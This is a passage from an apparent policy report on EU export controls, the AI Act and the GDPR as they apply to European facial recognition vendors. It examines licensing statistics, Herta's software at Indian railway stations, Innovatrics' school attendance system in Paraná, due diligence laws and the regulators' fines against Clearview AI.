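The software remains in the stations after the licensing decision, and the railway police can load a new watchlist whenever they like without approval from anyone in Spain. The vendor keeps some leverage, because sending a new version of the software abroad is another export. If the press has since reported that the police use the system against strikers, the vendor can no longer say it doesn't know, and an update could need a licence that the original sale did not.

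### The licensing figures for 2024

Member states report their decisions on cyber-surveillance items to the Commission, which publishes totals for the EU. The figures for 2024 appeared on 25 June 2026. The item counts below come from the staff document that the European Commission published with its report:

| Kind of item | Applications in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Telecommunications interception systems | 233 |
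| Communication monitoring software | 46 |
| Intrusion software | 18 |
| Internet surveillance systems | 11 |
| Other listed items | 4 |
| No published category | 8 |
| Total | 320 |

The last row is the difference between the total and the categories that the Commission published, and only this row could include applications for unlisted facial recognition. The reporting form, which Respectus also reproduces, has a code for unlisted cyber-surveillance items, but the 2024 data have no row with that code. They also have no row for forensic tools, for which Mulassano (2026), in *Dual-use goods* for the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, reported no applications. The eight missing applications may therefore concern unlisted items. But Luxembourg appears among the countries that granted licences and in none of the item rows, so some of the eight may instead be applications for which the Commission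 has not published Luxembourg's categories.

If all eight were for facial recognition, it would make up 2.5% of the applications. The true number could be zero, or slightly higher than eight, since one application may cover several kinds of item and the categories might overlap. Some face-matching products might also appear elsewhere in the statistics because they contain encryption that needs its own licence. In any of these cases, facial recognition would still be a small part of what licensing officials handle as surveillance equipment.

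Authorities granted 293 licences for cyber-surveillance items in 2024 and denied 13, or 4.2% of decisions. Another 14 applications may have been pending at the end of the year, or the exporters may have withdrawn them. In 2023 authorities granted 330 licences and denied 20, or 5.7%. A fall of seven denials is too small to show that officials have become more lenient.

Authorities deny a somewhat larger share of applications for surveillance equipment than for other dual-use goods. In 2024 they denied 487 applications for other dual-use goods and issued 18,549 individual licences, a denial rate of about 2.6% if nearly all the denials concerned individual licences. Officials seem to treat surveillance exports as a greater risk than machine tools, but they still approve more than 95% of surveillance applications.

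The applications named 71 destinations. Some, such as Switzerland and Canada, would worry few people, but the list also includes Azerbaijan, Egypt, Libya, Rwanda, Turkmenistan and Uganda. The Commission does not give the number of applications, the kind of equipment or the outcome for each country, so exports to Libya, for example, may have been refused.

### What Human Rights Watch found out

Human Rights Watch tried to fill these gaps by sending freedom of information requests to the licensing authorities of all 27 member states. Seven states supplied the data they had sent to the Commission. Eight authorities, two of them regional bodies in the same country, said they had reported no exports of surveillance items in the previous five years. The other twelve requests failed. France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which Human Rights Watch counts among the largest exporters, refused or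 did not answer.

Even this partial record was more informative than the EU totals. Bulgaria's data listed licences granted, not just applications, and showed that in 2022 the country allowed the export of intrusion software, interception systems or both to Azerbaijan, where security researchers had already documented the authorities' use of such tools against journalists and activists. Human Rights Watch worked out that Poland had licensed interception systems for Rwanda, because Poland's 2023 data contained applications for only one type of equipment and no denials. The Rwandan government has used spyware against dissidents and journalists since at least 2017.

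Human Rights Watch could not identify the products, the exporters or anyone these systems had harmed. Bulgaria's economy ministry wrote that it does not allow exports that conflict with its human rights commitments, but declined to discuss the Azerbaijani case, citing commercial secrecy. Poland's ministry said that several agencies examine the risk of abuse and had found no such risk in this case.

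Both exports bear on how Article 5 might work for facial recognition, though neither involved it. Interception systems are on the control list, so officials had to consider the sale in advance, and they approved it even though the destination's record was public. A vendor that notified the authorities about selling unlisted face-matching technology to a similar buyer could reasonably expect a licence.

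A Swedish company, MSAB, sells tools that get past a phone's passcode without the owner's consent and copy its messages, photographs and location history. Human Rights Watch found trade data showing exports of these tools to India, but Sweden's report to the Commission for 2023 listed no applications for surveillance items. The Swedish licensing authority explained that such tools may fall outside the definition of these items because their makers did not "specially design" them for covert surveillance. If officials can exclude a device for breaking into phones on this ground, they have an even stronger case for excluding a face-matching program that can be used in banks and airports. Other countries may read "specially designed" more broadly, so the same sale could need notification in one member state but not in another.

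The main complaint in the Human Rights Watch study is secrecy. The regulation requires an annual report on applications by item, member state and destination. In its reporting rules of January 2024, the Commission interprets this as requiring separate lists of items and destinations, with decisions given only as an EU total. Readers can therefore learn that someone applied to export to Rwanda and that someone applied to export interception systems, but not whether anyone applied to export interception systems to Rwanda.

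The Commission told Human Rights Watch that only a few companies exported such items when it adopted the rules, so publishing the combined data could have revealed their identities or breached commercial confidentiality. Another reason, given in the reporting rules, is that the details might help competitors undercut a country that had refused a sale. When two member states asked the Commission how to answer Human Rights Watch, it supplied wording for a refusal, which both used almost word for word.

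Human Rights Watch correctly replies that the regulation does not ask for company names and that the spreadsheets it obtained contained none. But in a small market, readers can sometimes identify a company from a table that doesn't name it. Human Rights Watch's account of the Bulgarian data soon mentions Circles, a surveillance company with a Bulgarian export licence, though it makes clear that nothing in the data connects Circles with the Azerbaijani sale. The confidentiality concern is therefore real, but it is less clear why it should prevail, since the legislators asked for this information and the companies concerned sell surveillance equipment to governments. The worry about undercutting also applies mainly to competitors outside the EU, because member states already share information about their refusals with one another.

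### Few denials need not mean weak controls

A denial rate covers only sales for which an exporter sought a licence. Exporters who expect a refusal may drop a sale before applying, perhaps after officials discourage them, and these abandoned sales go unrecorded. A strict and predictable system could therefore have very few denials.

If exporters had dropped 100 doubtful sales in 2024 before applying, the controls would have stopped 113 of 406 sales, or 28%. If vendors had instead sent out 100 face-matching systems without asking anyone, because they judged that their products fell outside the definition, the controls would have stopped 13 of 406 sales, or about 3%. The published denial rate would be 4.2% in both cases.

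EU export controls plausibly deter unlicensed sales of interception equipment, because it is on the control list, exporters know it needs a licence, and a company that ships without one risks a penalty. Facial recognition more likely leaves the EU without a licence because exporters decide that their products don't need one. The exporter makes the first judgment about its own product, and if it decides that no licence is needed, the sale doesn't appear in the licensing statistics. Officials can check, but in 2024 the whole EU had the equivalent of 415 full-time staff administering controls on all dual-use goods, and they and other agencies carried out 1,353 audits. Companies such as Herta in Spain and Innovatrics in Slovakia sell face matching outside the EU, so a lack of exports doesn't explain the statistics.

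The controls may still deter some sales, since a vendor might read the guidelines, consider the buyer and quietly decline to bid. Records of withdrawn applications, or of enquiries that never led to an application, would help show how often this happens, but the Commission publishes neither. The available figures are good evidence that licensing officials rarely consider facial recognition, but poor evidence of what vendors decide on their own.

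### The American approach

The United States has acted more openly than the EU against particular surveillance companies. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, which restricts American suppliers' sales to the foreign organisations it names. They included the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. The department cited the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in China's Xinjiang region.

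A listing of this kind leaves much less to the exporter's judgment than Article 5 does. The US government has already decided that an American chip supplier needs a licence to sell to Hikvision, so the supplier does not have to work out whether Hikvision will contribute to repression. But the Entity List controls supplies to these companies. It can make their products more expensive or harder to build, but it leaves them free to sell finished cameras to a police force in a third country.

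Controls on the surveillance systems themselves have come more slowly. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a licence requirement for certain facial recognition systems for scanning crowds. It had not adopted the proposal when President Biden left office in January 2025. The EU does have a rule in force that can cover facial recognition, but whether it applies depends on a difficult definition and on what the exporter knows.

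### National lists and the EU review

Article 9 of the regulation lets a member state control goods that the EU has not listed, for reasons of public security or human rights. The Commission publishes the resulting national lists, and Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) describes the most recent compilation. Other member states can then require their own exporters to get a licence for goods on those lists. If one country listed crowd-scanning software, the other 26 would have a legal basis for controlling it too.

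A country can also lower the level of knowledge that triggers a catch-all. Czech exporters, for example, need a licence for unlisted goods if they have "grounds for suspecting" one of the weapons-related or military uses in Article 4 (European Commission, 2026). Article 5 lets countries make the same change for cyber-surveillance items. If a country did so, the vendor in the railway example might have to apply for a licence even if it knew only of a risk, because a bad human rights record and a vague tender could be grounds for suspicion.

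Adding facial recognition to the common EU list, Annex I, would be a larger step. The Commission updates the list each year, mostly to match decisions by Wassenaar and the other international control regimes. The 2024 update added items such as nuclear equipment, toxins and noise reduction equipment. In January 2024 the Commission proposed that the EU also list goods on which the regimes had failed to agree in time, which could in principle allow it to list surveillance technology.

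The regulation is now under review, and the Commission held a consultation from July to 15 October 2026. Yang (2026) reported in *EU dual-use goods exporters asked for input on review of export* that the trade official Denis Redonnet said the review would examine the controls on cyber-surveillance technology. Yang added that the Commission wants better and more timely data from member states. Human Rights Watch wants exporters to publish their risk assessments, and governments to publish the exporter, end user, destination and decision for each application.

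Publishing export licences would expose questionable ones for interception systems, but it would do little about facial recognition as long as vendors can decide that they need no licence. Adding facial recognition to the control list would close that gap, because vendors would have to apply for a licence regardless of what they knew about the buyer. The entry would have to specify which kinds of face matching it covered. An entry covering every face-matching program would require licences for phone locks and passport gates, while one limited to software "specially designed" for covert surveillance would let vendors argue, as they can now, that theirs was designed for something else. The American proposal's focus on scanning crowds is more practical, because officials can test whether a product compares passing faces with a watchlist without establishing why it was built.

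## What do European companies sell abroad that they could not run at home?

European companies sell live facial recognition to police outside Europe, although the EU bans most police use of it. They also sell attendance systems to schools abroad, of a kind that European authorities have blocked. The two best-documented cases are Spanish software at railway stations in eastern India and Slovak software in schools in the Brazilian state of Paraná. Nobody has shown that either sale broke EU law.

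### Live face matching at Indian railway stations

About a million people a day pass through Howrah station in Kolkata. Around 100 cameras there compare faces in live video with photographs of wanted offenders, suspects and missing people. When the system finds a match, it alerts the railway police to the person's location. *Made in Spain* (Schmidt, Aggarwal and Carrascón, 2026) traces the facial recognition in a project covering hundreds of stations in the region to Herta Security, a Barcelona company. Local officials would not confirm whether Howrah itself uses Herta's software.

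Herta supplies the facial recognition for a surveillance system at Indian railway stations that others build and run. In 2022 a company in Delhi won the €11.5 million contract for the stations' video surveillance. The cameras come from IDIS, a South Korean manufacturer, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition and AI monitoring deployed in India’s largest railway network*. Startologic deployed Herta's technology, according to Biometric Update's *Indian Railways deploys Herta facial recognition to secure train stations*.

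The money came from the Nirbhaya Fund, according to Millennium Post's *Eastern Rly expands AI surveillance*. The Indian government set it up for women's safety in 2013, after a fatal gang rape on a Delhi bus. According to government data from 2024, about half of the fund's spending went to surveillance and policing, and 31% went to helplines and direct support for victims. Flavia Agnes, a Mumbai lawyer who estimates she has worked on 100,000 cases of violence against women, told Schmidt and the other interviewers that she had not seen such surveillance help identify an attacker. She said most attackers are people the victim knows.

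Estimates of the system's size vary by source. Herta's announcement appeared in Identity Week's *Herta’s facial recognition solutions successfully implemented at Indian Railways*, and the railway's plan appeared in The Statesman's *ER enhances security with advanced video surveillance* (2025). The other figures here come from Schmidt and colleagues.

| Figure | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| 230 stations, with "thousands" of cameras | Herta |
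| 392 stations planned, 231 in the first phase and 161 in the second | Eastern Railway, January 2025 |
| 540 facial recognition systems working at 143 stations | Eastern Railway, 2025 |
| More than 4,000 cameras across India using Herta's software | A source at one of Herta's Indian partners |
| About a million people on the railway watchlist | A local business partner of Herta |
| 140 facial recognition cameras in the city of Ahmedabad | A Herta marketing presentation |

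The railway's count of 540 is the most specific and the least favorable to the seller. Herta's announcement probably counts every camera in the first phase, including those that only record. The estimate of 4,000 could be right only if there were many installations outside the Eastern Railway, where Herta's partners spoke of fitting the software to more than 1,500 cameras in the future.

The watchlist figure is hard to believe as a description of live searches. If a million passengers a day each passed one camera, and the software compared every face with a million others, it would make a trillion comparisons a day. A false match rate of one in a million would produce a million false alerts a day, and even one in a billion would produce a thousand. The stations may search a much shorter list, or use a threshold so strict that they miss many of the people they want. Outsiders cannot check,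 because the railway publishes neither the list nor the criteria for adding someone to it. Passengers have no way to contest a false match.

### Would it be illegal in Spain?

Four scholars of EU law on AI and biometrics told Schmidt and colleagues that two of Herta's deployments in India, the railway system and the city-wide programme in Ahmedabad, would be unlawful in the EU. Catherine Jasserand of KU Leuven, a Belgian university, called them "too broad to fall under one of the exceptions". The exceptions cover searches for particular people, but not checking every commuter against a standing list. Spain has not passed the national law that the exceptions require, so its police cannot carry out even the searches they cover.

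The comparison is between two police forces, not two products. The AI Act does not stop Herta from selling the same software to Spanish police, who could use it to search recordings. Germany's federal police tested Herta's software at a Berlin station in 2017 and 2018.

Some of the other Indian deployments might be lawful in Europe. Herta's local partner said the software also runs in three Delhi prison complexes and at the Ram Mandir, a temple in Ayodhya, where it alerts the police to people on a watchlist. The AI Act's ban on live identification does not cover prisons, and it would cover the temple only if the temple searched for people on behalf of the police.

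### What Herta controls

Herta confirmed that India uses its technology but would not discuss customers. It told Schmidt and colleagues that it develops its products "in line with European data-protection principles", whatever the market, and cannot "control how public authorities or system integrators implement the technology".

If the first statement is accurate, one European design is sold everywhere, which is a de facto Brussels effect. The effect may still do little for Indian passengers because, as Herta rightly says in the second statement, the police choose the watchlist and the threshold. But Herta decides whom to supply, whether to include live matching and whether to keep sending updates. It also chose the capacity of its main product, BioSurveillance NEXT, whose data sheet advertises live searches of databases of up to 100 million people.

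Herta has also done more than most vendors to prepare for the AI Act. From May 2025 to June 2026 it took part in Spain's AI sandbox, a government programme in which companies test high-risk systems and adapt them to the Act. Biometric Update's *Herta says AI sandbox lays ground for AI Act-compliant public facial recognition* reports that the company used the programme to align its BioSurveillance software with the Act's principles, including human oversight, traceability, risk management and cybersecurity. Javier Rodríguez, Herta's founder and chief executive, said the Act should be seen as "the beginning of a more mature, responsible and trustworthy market".

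If Herta sells one version worldwide, Indian stations should eventually receive these improvements. Neither Herta nor the railway has said publicly whether this will happen. An audit log, which records who searched for whom, would cost little to include in every copy, so the theory predicts it will spread. But a log protects people only if a court or regulator can demand to see it, and India's data protection law largely exempts the police.

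The ban on live identification by European police took effect in February 2025. Eastern Railway, Herta's customer, kept adding stations in the financial year that began two months later, Millennium Post reports. The railway therefore saw no interruption when the product's most controversial use became illegal in most of Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung expected this result from a rule that binds mainly governments.

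Data from Indian passengers, whom EU law does not protect, may also have made Herta's software more accurate for people in the EU. A former senior researcher at Herta said that data from its early Indian deployments was central to fixing the software's poor performance on faces that were not white. *Banned in Europe, Scanning Faces in India*, the version of the investigation by its Indian partner, The Reporters' Collective, adds that the reporters could not verify this. Herta replied that it does not use customers' data for training "as a default mechanism", which leaves room for exceptions, and that any such use would need a clear legal basis.

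India is only part of Herta's market. By 2019 the company claimed more than 200 clients in 50 countries. A 2021 presentation lists Indonesian and Colombian police forces, Russian and Belarusian football grounds, and three airport projects, including one in Nigeria. Some of those contracts may have ended.

### Taking the register by face in Paraná

Teachers in Paraná used to call the register. Under the new system they photographed the class with a phone, and an app sent the pictures to a cloud server. Software there matched the faces to earlier photographs of the pupils and returned a list of those present. Anyone it missed was marked absent unless the teacher corrected the record.

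The matching software for the schools came from Innovatrics, a Bratislava company with annual turnover of more than €23 million. The state's education department worked through the state-owned IT company Celepar, which hired the Brazilian firm Valid, which brought in Innovatrics. The contract between Celepar and Valid reached 12.1 million reais, or about €2 million, according to Queiroz (2026), in *Paraná pode ser punido pela ANPD em meio à privatização da Celepar*. Innovatrics' share of that is not public.

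Schmidt and Coelho count more than 1,700 schools using the system since 2023. Diário do Noroeste, a newspaper in Paraná, printed the state government's figure of 1,667 in the first year. SC Media's *Brazil’s data authority orders halt to facial recognition in Paraná schools* (2026) gives 2,136 institutions and about a million pupils, but those numbers come from an assessment that the state wrote in 2021, before the system became permanent. Brazil's data protection agency, ANPD (2026), complains in its technical note on the case that the state never supplied newer ones.

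The million is therefore closer to the number of pupils enrolled than the number scanned. A union leader told Schmidt and Coelho that officials insist on the system at the start of each school year and later stop asking. The education department told them that teachers could choose whether to use it, but its May 2023 order, which ANPD reproduces, requires teachers to use it and allows a manual register only when the technology fails.

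Researchers at São Paulo State University tested the system in one Paraná school. It was 91.1% accurate, below the 95% required by the contract, and took two minutes instead of the promised 30 seconds. If 91.1% of pupils were recorded correctly, a class of 30 would have two or three mistakes each time attendance was taken. Mistakes matter because poor families can lose payments from Bolsa Família, a national welfare programme, if a child over six misses more than a quarter of classes. Schmidt and Coelho found no confirmed case of a family losing money this way, and Celepar says teachers can correct the record afterwards.

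### What happened to similar systems in Europe

A high school in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, tested facial recognition on 22 pupils for three weeks to record attendance. In August 2019 the Swedish data protection authority fined the school board under the GDPR. It held that pupils could not freely consent because the school had too much power over them, and that teachers could record attendance in less intrusive ways.

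In February 2020 an administrative court in Marseille stopped two planned trials of facial recognition at the entrances of high schools in Nice and Marseille. The judges found that the regional government had no power to set up such a system, that the pupils' consent was not valid, and that badges would have been enough.

Innovatrics supplied neither project, and both decisions came before Celepar signed the Brazilian contract in 2022. The decisions make it very likely that a European state school using the Paraná system would lose in court or before a regulator. But one national authority and one local court each decided a particular case, so the decisions do not ban such systems across the EU. The AI Act does not prohibit face matching for attendance either.

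The Paraná system did reach a school inside the EU. In 2024 the state government announced an agreement to try it at United Lisbon International School, a private school in Portugal. Diário do Noroeste reported that the state hoped to extend it to public schools later. The trial lasted three months. The school's owner says the school does not use the tool, and Celepar says it signed no permanent contract. Portugal's data protection authority announced an inquiry only after Schmidt and Coelho had asked about it, so European regulators do not always stop such systems at home either.

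### Why the Brazilian system stopped

On 4 August 2026 a senior ANPD official signed an order suspending the use of pupils' biometric data to record attendance in all of Paraná's public schools. ANPD's *Despacho Decisório nº 2/2026/SFI* (2026) covers every contractor and subcontractor, including Innovatrics, wherever their servers are. The order gave the state ten working days to prove that it had switched the system off, including the date and time. A court had refused to order a suspension in May 2025, in a prosecutor's lawsuit that was still open in 2026.

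ANPD gives reasons much like the Swedish ones. The state's rules let teachers take the register by hand when the network failed, so facial recognition could not be indispensable. The education secretary introduced the system by administrative order, without the law or regulation that Brazil requires for a public policy that uses sensitive data. The state also kept each pupil's biometric data for as long as the child was enrolled, which could be 14 years.

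The agency also asked what the suppliers did with the images. The contract required them to delete the images after processing, but the state could not show that it had checked, or that no supplier had trained its algorithms on them. Brazilian law can address this risk directly because the school authority is answerable for its contractors.

The order is a preventive measure, not a penalty. ANPD has since opened proceedings that could lead to a penalty, and the state has until 15 December 2026 to submit its defence, according to Queiroz. In March 2026, Caitlin Bishop of Privacy International could still reasonably point to weak enforcement in Brazil. Five months later the regulator had stopped the country's best-known deployment, though only after three years of use. EU law played no direct part in this. The seller never withdrew, and the regulator that stopped the deployment was the buyer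 country's own.

### Older sales to China and Jerusalem

In 2020, while the EU was negotiating its current export rules, Amnesty International reported that Morpho, a French company that later became part of Idemia, had won a contract in 2015 to supply facial recognition to the police in Shanghai. It also found that public surveillance networks in China used cameras from the Swedish company Axis, and that the Dutch company Noldus had sold emotion recognition software to Chinese institutions linked to policing. In 2023 Amnesty identified cameras made by TKH, another Dutch company, in occupied East Jerusalem.

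The Chinese sales happened under older rules, so they don't show how well the current ones work. Axis and TKH could still sell their cameras to most countries without a licence, because export controls leave out ordinary cameras. The software in Morpho's contract, however, might now count as a cyber-surveillance item.

### The sales that nobody sees

It is much harder to find a European vendor that turned down a buyer because of EU rules. The closest cases don't show this. In 2023 a representative of Innovatrics urged Chile's education ministry to adopt facial recognition in schools and kindergartens nationwide, citing its use in more than 1,000 Brazilian schools. The project never went ahead, but a company involved in the proposed pilot gave Schmidt and Coelho no reason. The Lisbon school did not keep the system after its trial, and nobody has said why. In Paraná, a Brazilian regulator intervened.

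Few refusals are on record, partly because of how reporters work. Schmidt and colleagues traced installed cameras through marketing material, business partners and railway announcements. A vendor that quietly declines to bid leaves no cameras to trace, and its would-be customer has little reason to talk. The reporters would have found the same stations in eastern India even if Herta had turned away ten police forces for each one it supplied.

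The reporters also picked these few cases because they were troubling, so the cases cannot show what a typical customer does with the software. But they do show that a company that works closely with European regulators can sell software abroad for a use that four specialists think would be illegal in Europe.

The replies from Herta that Schmidt and colleagues published don't mention any customers it rejected. This is weak evidence that it rejected none, because a company accused of selling to abusive customers has good reason to mention those it turned away. Herta may still have rejected some, since it treats customer information as confidential and journalists print only part of what companies send them.

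### European public money

The EU has helped fund research at both companies. Schmidt and colleagues put Herta's EU research funding at more than €3.3 million since 2020. The largest grant, €2.36 million between 2022 and 2024, went to the FUTURE project, which combined crowd behaviour analysis with facial recognition. The project's website described the facial recognition as a tool for police "to swiftly and accurately identify suspects and terrorists".

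It is not entirely clear where that grant came from. Biometric Update's *Herta launches facial recognition public safety project, awarded EU Seal of Excellence* reports that FUTURE met the quality threshold for EU funding but received none from Horizon Europe, the main research programme, because the budget had run out. It received a Seal of Excellence instead, a label that helps such proposals find money elsewhere. Both accounts could be true if EU money reached Herta by another route, such as a national scheme that the EU finances. Without FUTURE, the total falls to a little under €1 million.

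An earlier grant is easier to trace. CORDIS, the EU's public database of research projects, lists AWARE, a Herta project to recognise faces and detect panic in crowds. The project description says the project will comply with the GDPR. It also calls Herta "well-positioned worldwide" and forecasts €143 million in additional revenue by the third year. The EU's funders therefore knew they were backing a product for a world market and could have asked where Herta meant to sell it.

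Herta says that research may add to its general expertise but that EU funding does not "finance, operate or subsidise" particular deployments. That is probably accurate in accounting terms, but software costs a lot to develop and little to copy, so a grant for development still lowers the cost of serving every later customer.

Innovatrics received much less, close to €200,000 in 2018 and 2019, for a project on sorting photographs by the faces in them. That is under 1% of one year's turnover, and the company would very probably have sold software in Brazil without the money.

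The EU can influence exports through public funding in a way it cannot through the AI Act. A grant contract could require a company to report or limit certain exports, whether or not any law does. A company could avoid these terms by turning down the money, so they would work better on a small company that depends on grants than on one like Innovatrics.

The EU has also paid for surveillance abroad directly, through its aid budget. Under its trust fund for Africa, set up in 2015 to reduce irregular migration, it planned to equip Niger with surveillance cameras and a phone-tapping centre. Privacy International and other groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. In 2022 the Ombudsman found that the Commission could not show that it had consistently assessed the human rights risks of such projects. The finding was not binding, although EU law did reach these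 projects because the Commission was spending its own money.

### Due diligence laws

Corporate due diligence laws require large companies to look for human rights abuses connected with their business, at home or abroad, and try to prevent them. Compliance depends on what the company knew and did about a risk, whether or not its product is on a control list.

France passed the first broad law of this kind in 2017. It covers companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, counting subsidiaries. Each must publish a "vigilance plan" that identifies serious risks and sets out measures against them. Anyone with a legitimate interest can send the company a formal notice and, if it does not comply within three months, ask a court to order compliance.

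In 2022 the French group Data Rights and two Kenyan human rights organisations used this law against Idemia, which had supplied the equipment Kenya used to collect fingerprints and photographs for a national digital identity scheme. They argued that Idemia's plan ignored the risks to Kenyans, including those the scheme might exclude from public services. The parties settled after mediation, and Idemia agreed to revise its plan. This is the clearest case of a European law changing what a biometrics company did about people outside Europe. However, the settlement changed only the plan, and it came three years after Kenya had collected the data.

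The EU adopted its own due diligence directive in 2024 and cut it back in 2026, before it applied. It now covers only EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, and the duties start in July 2029. Lawmakers also removed the common EU rules on when victims can sue, leaving that question to national law.

Even for the largest vendors, the directive is poorly suited to surveillance because its duties cover partners that distribute, transport or store a product for the company, but not the customer's use of it. They do not cover a police force that loads a list of strikers into its cameras, for example. The directive also excludes the distribution of export-controlled goods once the authorities have approved the export.

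The companies in the Indian and Brazilian cases are much too small for the directive to cover anyway. Herta declared itself a small or medium-sized enterprise when it signed for the AWARE grant, and Innovatrics' turnover is about 1.5% of the directive's threshold.

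## Has the GDPR changed what companies do outside the EU?

The GDPR has changed what some websites do outside the EU, mostly where running one version was cheaper than running two. It has had no visible effect outside Europe on companies that build face databases from internet photographs. Regulators in four EU countries have fined one of them, Clearview AI of New York, about €96 million in total. As of April 2025, Clearview had paid none of the fines and its database was still growing.

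### Who the GDPR covers

The AI Act depends mainly on where a company supplies a product. The GDPR depends on who handles personal data and where the people concerned are. Under its Article 3, the law covers an organisation that does any of the following:

- handles data as part of the work of an office or other establishment in the EU, wherever the computers are and wherever the people live;
- offers goods or services, even free ones, to people in the EU;
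- monitors the behaviour of people in the EU, as long as the behaviour takes place there.

The GDPR does not apply to a camera in Delhi run by the Indian police. The police have no establishment in the EU, offer no goods or services to people there, and monitor behaviour that takes place in Delhi. A French tourist who walks past the camera has no more protection under the GDPR than anyone else, because its reach depends on location, not citizenship.

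Whether the GDPR applies to a European vendor depends on whether the vendor handles the footage. Herta, the Barcelona company behind the software at Indian railway stations, handles no passenger data if it only licenses the program. If its engineers copied footage to Barcelona to train a neural network, the GDPR would protect the Indian passengers in that footage as it protects Spanish ones. A former Herta researcher has claimed that Indian data improved the software. Reporters could not verify this, but the claim raises a question of EU law that the use of the cameras in India does not.

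An EU company that handles data on a foreign client's behalf is a "processor" under the GDPR, so it must keep the data secure and follow the client's instructions. But hiring an EU processor does not bring the foreign client under the law, according to guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, the body of national regulators. If Innovatrics had matched Brazilian pupils' faces on its own servers in Bratislava, the GDPR would have governed the security of the images but not whether the schools could take them.

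### Fewer trackers, at least for a while

Most research on the GDPR's effects abroad concerns websites, because outsiders can observe them. When a page loads, the visitor's browser usually also contacts other companies' servers for advertising, visitor statistics or embedded video. Each contact can pass on data about the visitor, and researchers can count these contacts automatically.

In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues tracked more than 110,000 websites from 12 months before the GDPR took effect in May 2018 until six months after. The sites made substantially fewer contacts with outside technology companies, even where the GDPR did not bind them. The fall was larger among less popular sites. This is the best evidence of a de facto Brussels effect in data protection, because sites changed their behaviour where no law required it.

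The study has no unaffected group for comparison because the change affected websites everywhere, so other events of 2018, such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook data, may explain part of the fall. It also covers only six months. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 leading websites and found that their use of outside technology companies fell by 15% for EU visitors in the week after the GDPR took effect. By the end of 2018 the fall had disappeared except among advertising companies. Regulators were watching those companies most closely, so the fear of enforcement probably mattered more than the text of the law.

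Whether a website treats Europeans separately is a more direct test of divisibility. *The Impact of User Location on Cookie Notices* (Van Eijk, Asghari and colleagues, 2019) checked whether cookie notices appeared on 1,500 European, American and Canadian websites when visited from 18 countries. The country of the website's address, such as .fr or .ca, explained much of the difference between sites, while the visitor's location generally had little effect, so most sites seemed to follow one rule for everybody. The exception was .com sites, which showed different notices to visitors inside and outside the EU. Many of these belong to international businesses, which have a reason to separate their visitors and the staff to do it. But a cookie notice is a small part of data protection, and a site can show everyone the same notice while handling their data differently.

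Studies of privacy policies disagree more. In *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), Frankenreiter found that many American online services set separate terms for Europeans, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies adopt the strictest rule everywhere to save money. Davis and Marotta-Wurgler argue in *Filling the Void* (2024) that the GDPR did spill over into the policies that American companies offer Americans. Both findings can be true, because a company can rewrite its general policy in a European style and still reserve certain rights for Europeans.

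Privacy policies are also weak evidence of what companies do, because a company can add a paragraph about deletion rights without building a way to delete the data. The tracker studies are more reliable because they record what a site does, though they cannot show what happens to the data once it reaches a company's servers.

### Microsoft's promise and Facebook's new contract

Two companies made opposite choices in the weeks before the GDPR took effect. Microsoft announced in May 2018 that it would extend the law's main individual rights to its consumer customers worldwide, so a customer in Brazil or Kenya could see, correct or delete the data Microsoft held, or take it to another service.

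Facebook moved users out of the GDPR's reach. Most of its users outside North America had a contract with its Irish company, so the GDPR would have covered them under its establishment test. Reuters reported in April 2018 that Facebook would move about 1.5 billion of them, in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America, to its American company's terms. Facebook said it would apply the same privacy protections everywhere. That may have been true of the settings users could see, but those transferred lost the right to complain to the Irish regulator under EU law.

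The two decisions are more similar than they look. Both companies could offer the same privacy controls worldwide, because most of the cost is in building a tool that shows or deletes a person's data, and adding users costs little more. Microsoft's offer was also voluntary. American authorities can punish a company for breaking a public promise, but the GDPR does not stop Microsoft from withdrawing the offer outside Europe.

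Companies apply a GDPR duty worldwide, rather than only in the EU, when it costs little per additional customer and loses few sales. Access tools, deletion tools and longer privacy policies meet these conditions. So did removing trackers from small websites, whose owners probably gained little from them and had no legal department to work out which law covered which visitor. Duties that reduce revenue, such as asking for real consent before tracking, spread less. The duty to answer to a European regulator did not spread at all, and Facebook rewrote 1.5 billion contracts to prevent it from doing so.

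The GDPR duties that a facial recognition vendor can meet cheaply outside the EU are documentation, security and a log of searches. The more important requirement, a legal basis for scanning a face, falls on the police force or company that runs the search, so the vendor can't export it with the software.

### Clearview AI

Clearview is a harder test of the GDPR than any website because the company itself collects the faces, many of which belong to Europeans. Its programs copy photographs of faces from the public internet, along with related data such as the page's address. The company stores a template of each face in a searchable database, according to the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). A police officer uploads a picture and receives similar faces with links to where they appeared.

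Clearview's database, unlike a police watchlist, can include anyone with a photograph online, and its size makes errors harder to avoid. If the software wrongly matched two strangers once in a million comparisons, a search of 60 billion images would return about 60,000 wrong pictures. Clearview must therefore use a far stricter matching threshold or show only the closest matches.

European regulators had little doubt that this was illegal. Privacy campaigners complained in several countries in 2021, and these decisions followed:

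| Country | Date | Penalty | Main orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | Erase data on people in Italy and stop collecting it |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.55 million | Delete images of UK residents and stop scraping them |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Delete data and stop collecting it |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 | Delete data on people in France and stop collecting it |
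| Austria | May 2023 | None | Erase the complainant's data and appoint an EU representative |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | Stop the violations, or pay up to €5.1 million more |

The French regulator had set a penalty of €100,000 for each day of non-compliance, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview denies jurisdiction of French regulator in response to €20M fine*. The additional €5.2 million fine equals 52 days at that rate. The regulator imposed it because Clearview sent no proof of compliance, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI*.

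The British regulator announced a provisional fine of £17 million in November 2021 but later lowered it to £7.55 million, according to the IAPP's *ICO lowers Clearview AI fine to 7.55M GBP*. The Austrian order was much narrower than the others because it concerned one complainant. The EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023) lists breaches including Clearview's failure to name a representative in the EU.

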